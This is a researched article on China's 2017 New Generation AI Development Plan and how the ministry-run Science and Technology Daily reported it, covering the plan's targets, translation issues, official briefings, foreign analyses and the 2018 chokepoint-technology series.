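# Science and Technology Daily and China's 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan

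## The newspaper and the plan it reported

The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan is a Chinese national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI). It set goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030, mostly for research and industry but also for law, ethics and safety. The State Council, China's cabinet, signed it on 8 July 2017 as document 35 of that year and published it on 20 July. The Ministry of Science and Technology led the drafting. It also publishes Science and Technology Daily (*Keji Ribao*), a national newspaper based in Beijing that reported on the plan for officials, researchers and companies.

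### A ministry's newspaper

The idea for the paper came from Tong Dalin, a veteran newspaperman who had become deputy head of the State Science and Technology Commission, the predecessor of the Ministry of Science and Technology. The economy, culture and education already had newspapers, and Tong wanted one for science. The paper's first president, Lin Zixin, recalled in Science and Technology Daily (2014) that the State Council agreed and gave it vice-ministerial rank, just below that of a ministry. The first issue appeared on 1 January 1986 under the name China Science and Technology News, and the paper took its present name a year later.

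In an anniversary supplement in Science and Technology Daily (2016), the paper's managers called it the main front of the Party and the state in science publicity. They pledged to uphold the "Party character" of the mainstream media and the old maxim that politicians should run newspapers, and to rely closely on the science authorities and serve them. The paper's president signed as a member of the ministry's Party group, the small body of senior Communist Party members that leads the ministry. These ties are the reason to read the paper as a guide to official thinking on science and not to expect it to investigate its publisher.

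When Beijing issues a national plan, a paper of this kind prints the text or long extracts, reports what officials say about it, interviews scientists and executives, and runs commentaries on why the plan matters. Science and Technology Daily covered the Communist Party's congress in October 2017 in a similar way. Two days after Xi Jinping's opening speech, its front page quoted the speech's lines on innovation, including one on merging AI with the real economy (Science and Technology Daily, 2017). It then turned to Bai Chunli, a congress delegate and president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, to explain and endorse the message. He credited recent achievements to sustained research, reform and supportive policy.

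The paper also reprints stories from other outlets, so the source line under an article matters. Xi sent the staff a letter for the paper's fortieth anniversary, and the science minister, Yin Hejun, read it out at the celebration. The English edition of Science and Technology Daily (2026) ran a story about it from Xinhua, the state news agency. In Xinhua's summary, Xi praised the paper for promoting the Party's theories, interpreting science policy and reporting achievements. In the Chinese text of the letter, which appears on the same page, Xi also asks the staff to keep to the "correct political direction", a phrase missing from the English story.

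The paper has some room to be candid. In the 2016 supplement, its editor-in-chief described it as a lookout that raises the big questions of the scientific world early, and Xi asked it in his letter to pass on the voices of researchers. It went much further in the spring of 1989, when it printed a factual account of the student protests in Tiananmen Square, with a large photograph, while few Chinese newspapers covered them at all. That coverage was exceptional, and on AI policy the paper is likely to be candid mainly about weaknesses that the authorities have already admitted.

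### Who drafted the plan

Li Meng, then a vice minister of science and technology, gave the official account of the drafting at a State Council Information Office (2017) press briefing the day after the plan was published. In July 2016, he said, Xu Kuangdi and other academicians (members of China's national academies) proposed a major state research programme in AI. The leadership quickly accepted the proposal and also ordered a full development plan. Vice Premier Liu Yandong took direct charge. The ministry wrote the draft with the National Development and Reform Commission, the government's planning body, and the Chinese Academy of Engineering, whose experts had done the groundwork. Several hundred specialists took part, some from companies. The Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's highest decision-making body, and the State Council both approved the result.

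The plan's last chapter also places the office for carrying out the plan inside the ministry and calls for annual and mid-term assessments. The plan does not name an outside assessor or commit to publishing the findings. DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy, published the plan in English as *Full Translation* (2017).

Under the plan, traditional and new media were to publicise new progress and results in AI quickly, so that its healthy development would become a consensus across society. They were also to guide public opinion on the social, ethical and legal difficulties that AI may bring. Science and Technology Daily was therefore covering a plan that gave newspapers a supporting role and that its own publisher had helped to write and now administered.

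### The three-step goals

The plan opens with a mixed assessment of China's position. According to the plan, China ranked second in the world in AI papers and patents and led in speech and image recognition, but it lacked major original results and trailed in basic theory, core algorithms, key equipment and high-end chips. The supply of top talent fell far short of demand. The plan then sets out three steps, each with a technical aim, monetary targets for the core industry and for related industries, and an aim for rules. The core industry is roughly the AI business itself, and related industries are the wider activity it drives.

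| Year | Technical goal | Core industry | Related industries | Laws, ethical norms and safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Technology and applications level with the world's best | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications world-leading | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First system of laws, ethical norms and policies; an ability to assess and control AI safety |
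| 2030 | Theory, technology and applications world-leading overall; a main world centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | A more complete system of laws, ethical norms and policies |

The core industry must grow by about 22 per cent a year to go from 150 to 400 billion yuan in five years, and then by about 20 per cent a year to reach 1 trillion by 2030. Growth in related industries is much less steady, at about 38 per cent a year up to 2025 and only 15 per cent a year afterwards. The drafters evidently expected AI to spread through the economy fastest in the early 2020s, but they gave no calculation for any of the figures.

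One famous phrase in the plan is less definite in Chinese than in English. In DigiChina's translation, China is to become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The State Council's original, *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), has no article before the noun, and *zhuyao* (主要) can mean "main" or "major". The phrase could be translated just as fairly as "a major world centre of AI innovation", which would be a much easier target to meet.

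In the column for rules, safety appears as a separate goal only in the 2025 entry. The 2030 entry lists more complete laws and norms but adds nothing on safety.

### Law, ethics and "controllable" development

The detail behind that column is in a late chapter on supporting measures, which includes a section on laws, regulations and ethical norms that *promote* the development of AI. The plan called for research on civil and criminal liability, the protection of privacy and property, and the secure use of information. It also called for a system for tracing decisions and holding someone to account. The law was to define the "legal subject" where AI is concerned, along with the rights and duties that follow, but the wording leaves open whether an AI system could be one. Self-driving vehicles and service robots were to get safety regulations first, with the stated aim of laying a legal foundation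 for putting the new technology to use quickly.

On ethics, the plan calls for a framework for cooperation between humans and machines and a code of conduct. In the Chinese text, the code is clearly meant for people who research, develop and design AI products. DigiChina's English translation, "ethical code of conduct and R&D design for AI products", makes this less clear. The plan also calls for assessments of AI's potential harms and benefits and for ways of handling emergencies. Internationally, China was to help study shared problems such as "robot alienation" (机器人异化). The plan does not define this term, which presumably covers machines that act against human purposes or escape human control.

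A separate section of the plan covers supervision and assessment. It says regulators should hold designers accountable and supervise applications, so that oversight runs from algorithm design through product development to use. Companies should discipline themselves, and the state should punish data abuse, privacy violations and unethical conduct more heavily. The plan calls for test methods and indicators that cover a system's complexity, risk, uncertainty, explainability and potential economic impact, and for a shared test platform to support safety certification. It treats employment as a near-term concern and social ethics as a long-term one.

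Almost all of this lists work to begin. Neither section names a responsible ministry or sets a penalty or any deadline beyond the three dates in the table.

The word "controllable" connects the provisions. It appears in the opening chapter, in the phrase "safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI", and again in the passages on applications and on supervision. The plan never defines it. An engineer might take it to mean that people can predict and stop a given system. But the supervision section is about keeping AI development as a whole within safe and controllable bounds, which sounds more like a state's ability to steer an industry.

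### Safety or security

The Chinese word behind these provisions is *anquan* (安全), which covers both "safety" and "security", and English versions of the plan translate it differently. In the plan's provision for 2025, DigiChina has "AI security assessment and control capabilities". The Foundation for Law and International Affairs, in its English version of the State Council's *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), translates the same phrase as "safety assessment and control capabilities". DigiChina's translators also varied their own wording, using "safe" in the opening chapter and "secure" in the section on supervision.

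CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains the difference between "safety" and "security" in a translator's note to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), its translation of a Chinese national standard for generative AI. It defines safety as the prevention of accidents and unforeseen problems, and security as the prevention of deliberate abuse or sabotage. CSET used "safety" for most of the document because the standard is mainly concerned with accidents and unforeseen problems. The standard's original English title uses "security".

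"Security" has a further sense in Chinese politics. Hellström, in *Security*, an entry in a dictionary of official Chinese terms, explains that state security means consolidating the Communist Party's rule and protecting it from threats at home and abroad. Alex Colville, in the China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), found this sense in recent AI standards, which require developers to guard against 31 risks. Violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, come first on the list. Colville was arguing against a more hopeful view, which he attributes to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that *anquan* in Chinese policy documents has begun to include international concerns, including existential risks from AI.

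Standards from 2025 cannot settle what the drafters meant in 2017, but the plan's own text supports a broad reading. The section on supervision starts with national security and state secrets, then covers jobs, ethics and product testing, using the same word throughout. Elsewhere, the drafters praised AI's ability to detect shifts in group thinking and psychology, and called AI irreplaceable for maintaining social stability. They seem to have meant both safety and security, without separating them. If so, the safety goal for 2025 would cover testing whether a self-driving car brakes in time and whether a chatbot avoids forbidden political topics.

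### Which goals can be measured

The yuan targets are hard to check because the drafters defined neither core industry nor related industries, and did not specify whether "scale" means revenue, output or value added. Official statistics could not settle these questions. *Research on Statistics and Accounting of Artificial Intelligence* (Peng, Peng and Chen, 2022) reported that no unified standard for measuring AI existed in China or abroad and that statistical work had fallen behind practice. The paper proposed counting the foundations of AI, AI products, and applications of AI. Depending on which of these layers are counted, a factory that installs intelligent robots might add nothing to the total, only the price of the robots, or a share of everything it makes. *Reflections and Practices on Statistical Monitoring of the Artificial Intelligence Industry* (Zhu, Geng and He, 2026) still described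 an "urgent need" for a monitoring system with a clear scope. Any announcement that China has met a yuan target therefore depends on whose definition of the industry is used.

The technical goals are even vaguer. The plan gives no benchmark, list of technologies or named rival for "level with the world's best" or "world-leading", and it doesn't specify how many leading companies China should have by 2020. The industry ministry's action plan for the years to 2020, which appears in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), added some concrete metrics, but only for the first of the three steps.

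The goals for rules are easier to judge in one respect, since anyone can look up whether a law or a code of ethics exists. The 2020 goal was easy to meet, because a handful of documents would satisfy "some areas". An ability to assess and control AI safety is harder to verify. An outsider can confirm that China has test methods, standards and bodies to apply them, but would need the test results to know whether these would detect a dangerous system. The plan does not require anyone to publish those results.

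## How the plan was explained in 2017

### Four gaps, three months before the plan

Science and Technology Daily, the ministry's newspaper, was running a regular AI page, "AI Lab", by September 2016, before China had a national plan for AI. On 13 April 2017 it carried an article by a staff reporter, Ma Aiping, titled *想要领跑，中国AI还差四个补足* (roughly, "To take the lead, Chinese AI still has four gaps to fill"). Ma (2017) credited the list of gaps to a recent report by the American consulting firm McKinsey and added figures and quotations from other people. The article's opening also closely follows the introduction to McKinsey's Chinese-language report of March 2017.

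The first gap was between research and its use. China and the United States together published nearly 10,000 journal papers on AI in 2015, about twice the combined total of Britain, India, Germany and Japan. China had passed the United States in number of papers, but its research had less influence, and the United States had many more start-ups. Ma's subheading was about slow practical application, which the evidence hardly supports. Further down, Ma reported McKinsey's view that China's algorithms were close to other countries' in applications but far behind in basic research.

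Talent came second. More than half of American data scientists had over ten years' experience, while over 40 per cent of China's had less than five. Fewer than 30 Chinese universities had laboratories focused on AI, and most of the country's AI scientists worked on computer vision or speech. Baidu, the search company, was offering 15 per cent more pay to specialists who moved back from the United States.

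The third gap was infrastructure, above all chips. Zhu Min, the head of a finance institute at Tsinghua University, told the paper that China spent more than 200 billion dollars a year on imported chips. He said China designed almost no chips of its own and mostly did packaging, the last stage of production. Ma added that in 2015 the US government had stopped Intel, Nvidia and AMD from selling high-end supercomputer chips to Chinese institutions. But Ma also cited two strengths, a state chip fund of over 20 billion dollars and the Sunway TaihuLight, a supercomputer with Chinese processors that became the world's fastest in June 2016.

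The fourth gap was in sharing data. Chinese technology companies held huge amounts of data on their own platforms, but China lagged behind the United States in common standards and in exchange between platforms. It ranked 93rd in the world for the openness of government data, and its limits on moving data across borders put it at a disadvantage in international work. This was the boldest item on the list because the obstacle was government policy, and it may have been easier to print as McKinsey's finding than as the paper's own.

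Ma's article also cited the research firm iiMedia, which put China's AI industry at 10.06 billion yuan in 2016 and expected it to grow by 51 per cent in 2017. By that measure, the core industry would have had to almost double every year to reach the plan's 2020 target, though the plan's drafters probably counted much more as part of the industry than iiMedia did. Estimates of the world market were just as uncertain. Ma cited a McKinsey forecast that AI applications would be worth 127 billion dollars by 2025, but the "AI Lab" page of September 2016 had given the same figure for the global AI market in 2015.

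None of the four gaps concerned law, ethics or safety. Another article on the April page touched on these subjects only briefly. Gao Bo, also a staff reporter, described software that had helped police in Guangxi find a suspect in a murder unsolved for 15 years. The software linked records of who had been where and when. Tools from the same company could also identify pickpockets, because they travel differently from commuters, and the company's founder said the product was in use in more than 200 cities. Gao ended with the founder's assurance that personal information would not be misused, and quoted nobody else on the point.

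### From preview to publication

Wan Gang, the minister of science and technology, announced the coming plan on 29 June at the World Intelligence Congress in Tianjin. In *China intending to take lead with national AI plan*, published in the state newspaper China Daily, Ma and Zhang (2017) reported that Wan promised core research projects, more money for training and faster use of AI in education, healthcare and security. He also wanted foreign companies to open research centres in China. Their account of the speech does not mention law or ethics.

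Wan said the plan was ready and would soon go out "for public review". The State Council signed the final text nine days later, which left little time for a consultation, if that is what he meant.

The executives China Daily interviewed each saw ways the plan could benefit their own business. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, said that China would lead the world because it had about 700 million internet users who readily adopted new technology. Liu Qingfeng, the chairman of the speech-recognition company iFlytek, expected help with investing in foreign companies. A regional president at the German company Bosch compared the plan's likely effect to that of Made in China 2025, the industrial policy for manufacturing.

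The government published the plan on the evening of 20 July. The State Council's English announcement, *China issues guideline on artificial intelligence development* (2017), gave the 2030 goal as becoming "a global innovation center", with an indefinite article that DigiChina's translators did not use. It also described the 1 trillion yuan target as "total output value", which is more specific than the plan's word, "scale". A short news item in English is weak evidence of what the drafters meant, but it shows that government staff read the goal in the more modest way.

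### Li Meng's briefing on 21 July

The next morning Li Meng, the vice minister, took questions with two of the ministry's department heads. The State Council Information Office transcript has seven questions, five of them from mainland state media. The mood was friendly. The People's Daily reporter used a stock Chinese compliment, telling Li that listening to him was worth more than ten years of study.

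Phoenix Television, a Hong Kong broadcaster, asked whether China meant to challenge American dominance. Li said that the plan was not a challenge to any country. He placed China in the global "first tier", citing its papers and patents, its lively start-ups and its lead in speech recognition, machine vision and machine translation. He also repeated the weaknesses acknowledged in the plan, in basic theory, core algorithms, chips and talent, and said that Chinese companies and institutes had not yet built an industrial network with international influence. His answer covered, in some form, three of the four gaps in Ma's article, but not data sharing.

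Li's explanation of "new generation" tells a reader what kind of technology the ministry had in mind. He said that it was mainly AI built on big data, and he listed five changes:

- Systems learn from data and no longer depend on knowledge that people write in by hand.
- They reason across text, images and sound together.
- People and machines work jointly, where engineers once aimed at a machine that was intelligent by itself.
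- Networks pool the intelligence of many people.
- Research moves from robots that resemble people to autonomous systems of all kinds, including factories and drones.

He also divided AI into three stages. "Weak" AI improves particular tasks with existing techniques. "Strong" AI comes very close to human intelligence and would need breakthroughs in brain science, and "super" AI would go beyond that. Li said strong AI would arrive around 2050, which he gave as the general international view rather than a ministry forecast. On that timetable, the plan would end in 2030, about two decades before strong AI arrived.

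One of the seven questions was about risk. A reporter from China News Service asked how the government would handle problems like the public row over a driverless Baidu car's trip on Beijing's Fifth Ring Road. Li did not mention the car in his answer, but said that although AI's development was somewhat uncertain, its effects on the economy and society were "controllable" overall. He argued that technology had created far more jobs than it destroyed over the long run, even though machines had put workshop craftsmen out of work and assembly lines had done the same to workers in older factories. He said the government would have to forecast which jobs AI would change and retrain people accordingly. He added that the plan had a chapter on law and ethics, and that specific policies would follow after thorough research.

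Economists often make this argument about jobs, and it may be right about the long run. But it has little bearing on a worker who loses a job at fifty, and Li did not estimate how many people AI would displace or how soon. His use of "controllable" also went further than the plan, which sets controllable development as an aim. Li presented control over AI's effects as something China could already count on, and his only stated reason was that the drafters had thought about the problems.

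Elsewhere in the briefing, AI appeared as a means of control. Asked when it would reach ordinary people, Li said it already had, and mentioned smart homes and a highly automated battery plant in Ningbo. He then turned to public security, saying that cameras let officials look back after an incident, while an intelligent system could warn them beforehand. He did not mention privacy anywhere in the transcript.

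Much of the remaining time went to the research programme. Qin Yong, head of the ministry's high-technology department, described a "1+N" structure. The "1" was a new major project on AI theory and shared core techniques, and the "N" stood for existing programmes in related fields such as robotics, brain science and quantum computing. Li said the project would be the sixteenth national research project for 2030, added to an original list of fifteen. The government would pay for core and long-range work and leave the rest to companies, with some venture capital alongside.

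The transcript is useful because press coverage differs from it on a small point. According to the China Daily report *Push for AI to strengthen global links* (Zhang, 2017), Li welcomed companies "such as Google and Amazon" to set up research centres in China. In the transcript, the questioner from the Financial Times names the two companies. Li welcomed leading foreign AI companies in general and did not mention research centres, although Wan had mentioned them in June.

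### Wang Zhigang's interview with Xinhua

On the same day, Wang Zhigang, the ministry's Party secretary and a vice minister, gave a long interview to Xinhua. He made many of the same points as Li and listed almost the same weaknesses. He said China's unique advantages included its mass of data, technical skills, strong demand and open market. He did not repeat the complaint in Ma's article that so much of the data was inaccessible.

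Wang said more than Li about the harm AI could do. He called AI a "double-edged sword" that could change the structure of employment, upset law and social ethics, invade privacy and challenge the norms of international relations. He said the government had to keep AI on a "safe, reliable and controllable" path. He described three kinds of measures: research on law, supervision of products and companies, and help for workers and others affected by AI (training, insurance and social assistance). Most of this paraphrases the plan, and Wang added no dates, budgets or names of agencies.

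He listed the ministry's near-term steps, which were to start the major research project, set up local pilot zones, support leading companies in building open-source platforms, and combine policy research with publicity and the guidance of public opinion. The pilot zones were to try out policies and regulations, among other reforms, but the list did not include the plan's early safety rules for self-driving vehicles and service robots. Xinhua's English report, *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017), led with Wang's view that the plan was a major step towards making China a global leader in science and technology.

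### The plan on the paper's "AI Lab" page

On 27 July, a week after the release, Science and Technology Daily's "AI Lab" ran a long article on AI in hospitals by staff reporters Li Ying and Zhai Dongdong, under a headline telling doctors not to panic. They described a contest in Beijing between four senior doctors and a program that screens cervical smears. Both sides read seven slides and reached identical diagnoses, the doctors in about 20 minutes and the program in under five. Seven slides were enough to show that the program was fast, but too few to show that it was reliable. The reporters wrote that many doctors wanted the help because a pathologist in China might read 200 or 300 slides a day, compared with nearly 100 in the United States.

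The plan takes up one paragraph of the article. Li and Zhai listed its medical goals, among them surgical robots, diagnostic assistants and automatic reading of scans, but left out its provisions on law and ethics. They took one worry seriously, whether AI would replace doctors, and let a range of specialists answer it. Several said a doctor must make or check the final decision. Two experts in traditional Chinese medicine doubted that software could do their work at all, while a third thought AI would help standardise the field and spread it abroad. Nobody in the article discussed who would be liable for a missed cancer, or whether patients had agreed to let companies train programs on their scans, although the plan had called for work on liability and privacy.

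Below it, Science and Technology Daily reprinted a Xinhua story on AI in finance. The story promoted a wealth-management company and relied on Stephen Ibaraki, an investor who had just joined that company's advisory committee. Xinhua credited him with predicting that AI would raise China's GDP by 26 per cent by 2030, a figure China Daily had attributed to the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers a month earlier. The story also ranked China first in the world for AI research output, whereas the plan and Wang ranked it second in papers and patents.

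On 24 August the page covered software that detects pornography. A scandal over obscene jokes in popular homework apps had prompted the coverage, as well as a nationwide clean-up by several government departments. Science and Technology Daily reported that a human moderator looked at about 20,000 pictures a day, and it quoted one company's operations director on the strain of the job. Here AI served *anquan* in its political sense, as a tool for enforcing the state's rules on content. The reporter shows genuine sympathy for the moderators, and there is a good case for sparing them the work.

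That summer, ministry officials discussed law, ethics and safety in answer to one of seven questions at the briefing and one of six in Wang's interview. The hospital article didn't discuss them, although mistakes in medicine can kill. But "AI Lab" was a features page whose editors chose stories about products, so it doesn't show how the paper's front page or commentators handled the plan.

### The November launch

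The ministry began carrying out the plan on 15 November 2017 with a meeting to start the major research project, according to USITO's *China Launches Implementation of National AI Development Plan*, a notice from a trade body for American technology companies in China. The government also set up an office to promote the plan, with fifteen ministries and departments involved. Wan Gang spoke about combining AI with the real economy and giving companies the main role. The ministry's leaders also mentioned risks to jobs, ethics and privacy, and called for government, industry and universities to work together on them.

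The ministry then named the first four open innovation platforms, each a shared base for AI development in one field under one company. *AI 'national team' to boost technological development in China*, Guo's article for China's English-language state broadcaster CGTN, described what each company already had.

| Company | Field | Existing product | Results or plans in late 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
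| Baidu | Self-driving vehicles | Apollo, open-source driving software | Over 6,000 developers; autonomous vehicles with a bus maker by the end of 2018 |
| Alibaba | Smart cities | City Brain, a traffic system in Hangzhou | Control of 128 traffic signals; average car speed up 15 per cent |
| Tencent | Medical imaging | Miying, which reads scans for signs of disease | A check for oesophageal cancer in under four seconds, with 90 per cent accuracy |
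| iFlytek | Speech | Voice input and translation | Over 500 million users of its input software |

The results for Alibaba and Tencent came from the companies themselves. A single accuracy figure is also of limited use in cancer screening, because a patient needs to know how often the program misses a tumour and how often it raises a false alarm.

All four products existed before the ministry chose them (City Brain since October 2016), so the ministry was giving official standing to work that companies had begun for their own reasons. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018), an essay by two analysts of Chinese technology policy, describes the same pattern across the industry, where the big companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets. The ministry kept to this model and later issued guidelines for companies that wanted to build such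 platforms. Ten more platforms started in late August 2019, according to a note to CSET's *Ministry of Science and Technology Notice on the Publication of the Guidance*.

Self-driving vehicles were among the products the plan prioritized for safety regulations. Baidu intended to have its vehicles in production in little more than a year, which put some pressure on the rule-makers.

### How foreign analysts read the plan

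Foreign observers first read the plan as a contest with the United States. Cadell and Jourdan (2017), in *China aims to become world leader in AI, challenges U.S. dominance*, reported for Reuters on 21 July that China planned to lead the world by 2025, five years before the plan's own date for overall leadership. Li Meng denied the same day that the plan challenged anyone. But a plan that aims for first place can hardly avoid challenging others, whatever its drafters intended.

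Michael Feldman, who wrote for TOP500, a site that ranks supercomputers, thought that China was taking the same general approach to AI as it had to supercomputing (Feldman, 2017). There it had developed the core technology, recruited top people and drawn on domestic expertise. The comparison makes the plan look promising, because the approach had worked for Sunway TaihuLight. But the plan had no measure of leadership in AI comparable to the speed by which supercomputers are ranked.

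DigiChina's translators published the fullest analysis, *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), on 1 August. In its first part, Rogier Creemers, then at the Leiden Asia Centre, compared the plan to a child's list for Santa Claus, with little on how to get the presents except by spending money. He argued that it was "not a moonshot", because landing a person on the Moon was a single clear objective. He thought some phrases were there only to keep parts of the bureaucracy happy. Creemers still expected the government to put real resources into the plan, but he thought outsiders exaggerated its foreign aims. In his view, the leadership cared most about problems at home, such as the cost of healthcare in an ageing country.

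Elsa Kania, in the third part, took the plan's ambition more literally. She saw a broad and detailed agenda for building up China's own capacity to innovate, and thought China might overtake the United States. She also gave much more weight to military and police uses, which Li and Wang had covered only briefly. The plan called for civilian and military institutions to share AI advances and for the military to apply them to command decisions and defence equipment. At home, the authorities were already using facial recognition to track down criminals and dissidents. Creemers and Kania differ mainly in emphasis, since a bureaucratic wish list can still direct a great deal of money to the army and the police.

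Paul Triolo and Graham Webster, who wrote the middle part, asked whose interests the plan served. They called the Ministry of Science and Technology a "waning" institution that, to stay relevant, had tied AI to almost every other programme it ran. They doubted that officials would lead the work, because companies held the data and could pay for the best people. The ministry was promoting its own place in government as well as a technology, which is another reason to read its explanations with some care.

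They also doubted that one country could lead in AI as a whole, because a company with the world's best Chinese-language software might not be able to sell the same service in English. However, Creemers and colleagues viewed the plan's approach to rules more favourably than the ministry's presentation would have suggested. Triolo and Webster judged that the plan took an "uncommonly foresighted approach" by recognising so early a need for laws and ethical principles. They added that the rules would reflect the Chinese government's ideology, and urged the United States and the European Union to develop rules of their own.

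## Weaknesses, ethics principles and the 2020 goals, 2018 to 2022

### Thirty-five technologies China could not make

On 16 April 2018 the US government banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker that had sold products to Iran and North Korea despite American sanctions. ZTE relied heavily on American chips, and the ban nearly put it out of business. Three days later, according to The China Project's *China should stop exaggerating its technological advancements* (2018), Science and Technology Daily began a series on core technologies in which China lagged. The series eventually covered 35 technologies, all of which China had to import because its own companies could not make them well enough or in large enough quantities.

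Gao Bo, who had written about police software for the "AI Lab" page a year earlier, opened the series with an article on photolithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. CSET's *35 Key "Stranglehold" Technologies* (2021), a translation of a summary from the Ministry of Education's website, gives the main figures. The best Chinese machine worked to a precision of 90 nanometres, about the level of a 2004 Pentium processor, and foreign machines to a dozen or so nanometres. China's most advanced mass-produced chips were at 28 nanometres and the best foreign ones at 10, a gap of two generations. These entries matter most for the 2017 plan because training large AI systems takes many advanced chips. Defense One (2024) counted eight entries on the design and manufacture of such chips.

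Other articles covered parts and software that AI products need. Almost all self-driving cars with lidar, a sensor that maps its surroundings with laser beams, used units from the American company Velodyne. This dependence was awkward for the ministry, which had just made self-driving vehicles one of its first four platforms. In touch sensors for robots, a Japanese product with 100 sensing points cost 100,000 yuan, while Chinese products mostly had a single point and cost about 100 yuan. Three foreign companies took 70 per cent of world revenue from chip-design software.

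The entry on "core algorithms" covers the control software that moves the joints of an industrial robot, not the core algorithms that Li Meng had named among China's weaknesses in AI. None of the 35 entries is about machine learning. Better evidence on machine learning comes from a 2018 conference session in Suzhou on the shortcomings of Chinese AI, which Zhao Juecheng (2018) covered for the nationalist newspaper Global Times. Wang Haifeng, a senior vice-president of Baidu, said there that Europeans and especially Americans had first proposed most of the theories and algorithms in use.

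In *Appendix: Key Details of the 35 "Chokepoint" Technologies*, CSET also compiled the explanations that the paper's reporters and their experts gave for each gap. The head of a Shanghai lithography machine maker recalled an engineer from ASML, the Dutch market leader, telling him that he could not copy ASML's machines even if he had the blueprints. Li Guojie, a computer scientist and academician, said that "you can't close the gap just by throwing money at it". Creemers had complained in 2017 that the plan offered little besides money. Li also said that China had wavered over government purchases of domestic chips, and asked how the chips could improve if nobody used them. Another engineer asked why the state could subsidise household appliances for the countryside but not computers with Chinese chips.

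Some of the experts were hopeful. Hu Weiwu, who worked on the Loongson processors, thought China could have coped with the ZTE ban if it had come in 2023, and might have a competitive chip ecosystem as early as 2025. That looks too optimistic, since in October 2024 Defense One still described reliance on foreign chips as a huge vulnerability for China's economy and military.

CSET called the series a notable exception in Chinese state media in an issue brief. Policy documents often include complaints that "others" control key technologies, but they rarely name the technologies or who controls them, and the newspaper named both. CSET also found that many Chinese companies bought foreign components because they doubted the quality of Chinese ones, and that university breakthroughs often failed to reach the market. Ma's 2017 article had listed the same gap between research and use first. The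 plan left most applied work to companies, so it depended on them buying Chinese parts that they did not yet trust.

### Liu Yadong's speech and the limits of criticism

On 21 June 2018 Liu Yadong, the paper's editor-in-chief, defended the series at a seminar in Beijing. He said that the gap with the developed West should be common knowledge, but that people who hyped China's achievements had "fooled the leadership, the public and even themselves". The translation is from the South China Morning Post's *China must stop fooling itself it is a world leader in science* (2018). Cinemas had recently shown *Amazing China*, a propaganda documentary about the country's progress under Xi, and Liu said that the public also needed to know where China was "not amazing".

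The speech set off what China Policy, an advisory firm, called a fierce debate between "patriots and rationalists". Accounts differ on how Global Times responded. The South China Morning Post and The China Project quote an approving commentary, which The China Project attributes to Global Times editor Hu Xijin, writing under a pseudonym. The Diplomat's *Liu Yadong, Mr. Science, and China's Shaky Modernity* (2018) reports that Global Times accused Liu of extolling "Western technology". The newspaper may have printed both views, but the approval is better documented.

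Liu probably took little risk in June. The government had reportedly told Chinese media to play down Made in China 2025 because Donald Trump was attacking it in the trade dispute, and Liu argued that boasting gave foreigners grounds to call China a threat. A South China Morning Post editorial described Liu's remarks as "seemingly reflecting official views". Li Meng and Wang Zhigang had admitted many of the same technical weaknesses a year earlier, though in much less detail.

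In August, Liu went further and blamed weak basic research, as well as fraud and corruption among academics, on a lack of "scientific spirit", according to the South China Morning Post's *A century on, China still lacks the drive for scientific truth* (2018). Trym Aleksander Eiterjord wrote in The Diplomat that Liu extended the charge from scientific institutions to society as a whole. Eiterjord thought the remedy would probably require more room for democracy, which Liu never mentioned. Liu kept the editor's job and in June 2019 lectured to more than 600 people on China's technological gap, citing Science and Technology Daily's own reports, according to Wuhan University's *Liu Yadong Talked about Technological Innovation* (2019).

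A ministry paper could therefore name foreign suppliers, fault Chinese products and print an academician's complaint about government purchasing. It was less critical of the leadership and the ministry. Liu presented the leadership as victims of the hype. In CSET's notes on the chip, sensor and software articles, nobody blames the ministry's research programmes. The only programme mentioned is the long-running 863 Project, which is credited with a sensor close to world level.

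The paper's own reporting was similarly balanced. Eight days after Liu's June speech, Science and Technology Daily reported on its front page that the American supercomputer Summit had ended China's five years at the top of the world ranking. Fu Haohuan, a scientist at Tsinghua University, recalled a story about an American expert who asked in 2010 whether China could do first-rate science with its fastest machine or only show it off. The paper conceded that the question was harsh but fair. It also cited insiders who believed China could have built a machine as fast as Summit and was simply working to its own timetable.

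### The technical goal for 2020

The plan's goal was for China's AI technology to match the world's best by 2020. Jeffrey Ding made an early outside estimate of the gap in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He estimated each country's share of the world total for four drivers of AI (chips, data, research and commercial activity), and scored China at 17 out of 100 and the United States at 33. China trailed in everything but data, and data would have had to count more than four times as much as each of the other drivers for the two countries to score the same. Ding called the index a first attempt and cautioned against relying on the exact numbers. It is a baseline for 2018 only, but two years was a short time to close a gap that large.

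The industry ministry had meanwhile turned part of the vague goal into numbers. DigiChina's *Chinese Government Outlines AI Ambitions Through 2020* (2018), a translation of the ministry's three-year action plan, includes these targets for 2020:

| Field | Target |
|---|---|
| Chips for training AI | 128 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, and over 1 trillion per watt |
| Chinese speech recognition | 96 per cent average accuracy; over 92 per cent from five metres away |
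| Face recognition in complex moving scenes | Over 97 per cent of faces detected; over 90 per cent correctly identified |
| Chinese–English translation | Over 85 per cent accuracy in both directions |
| Medical imaging | Over 95 per cent detection of common diseases; under 1 per cent false negatives and under 5 per cent false positives |

The medical targets separate missed cases from false alarms, unlike Tencent's single accuracy figure for its cancer check. But the targets are not quite consistent. A system that misses fewer than 1 per cent of cases must detect more than 99 per cent of them, so either the 95 per cent target is redundant or the drafters were measuring something else.

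The ministry also invited companies to compete for the work. The 2018 *Work Plan Unveiling the Key Tasks for Innovation*, translated by CSET, covers 16 application areas with goals for 2020 and includes forms for companies seeking government support.

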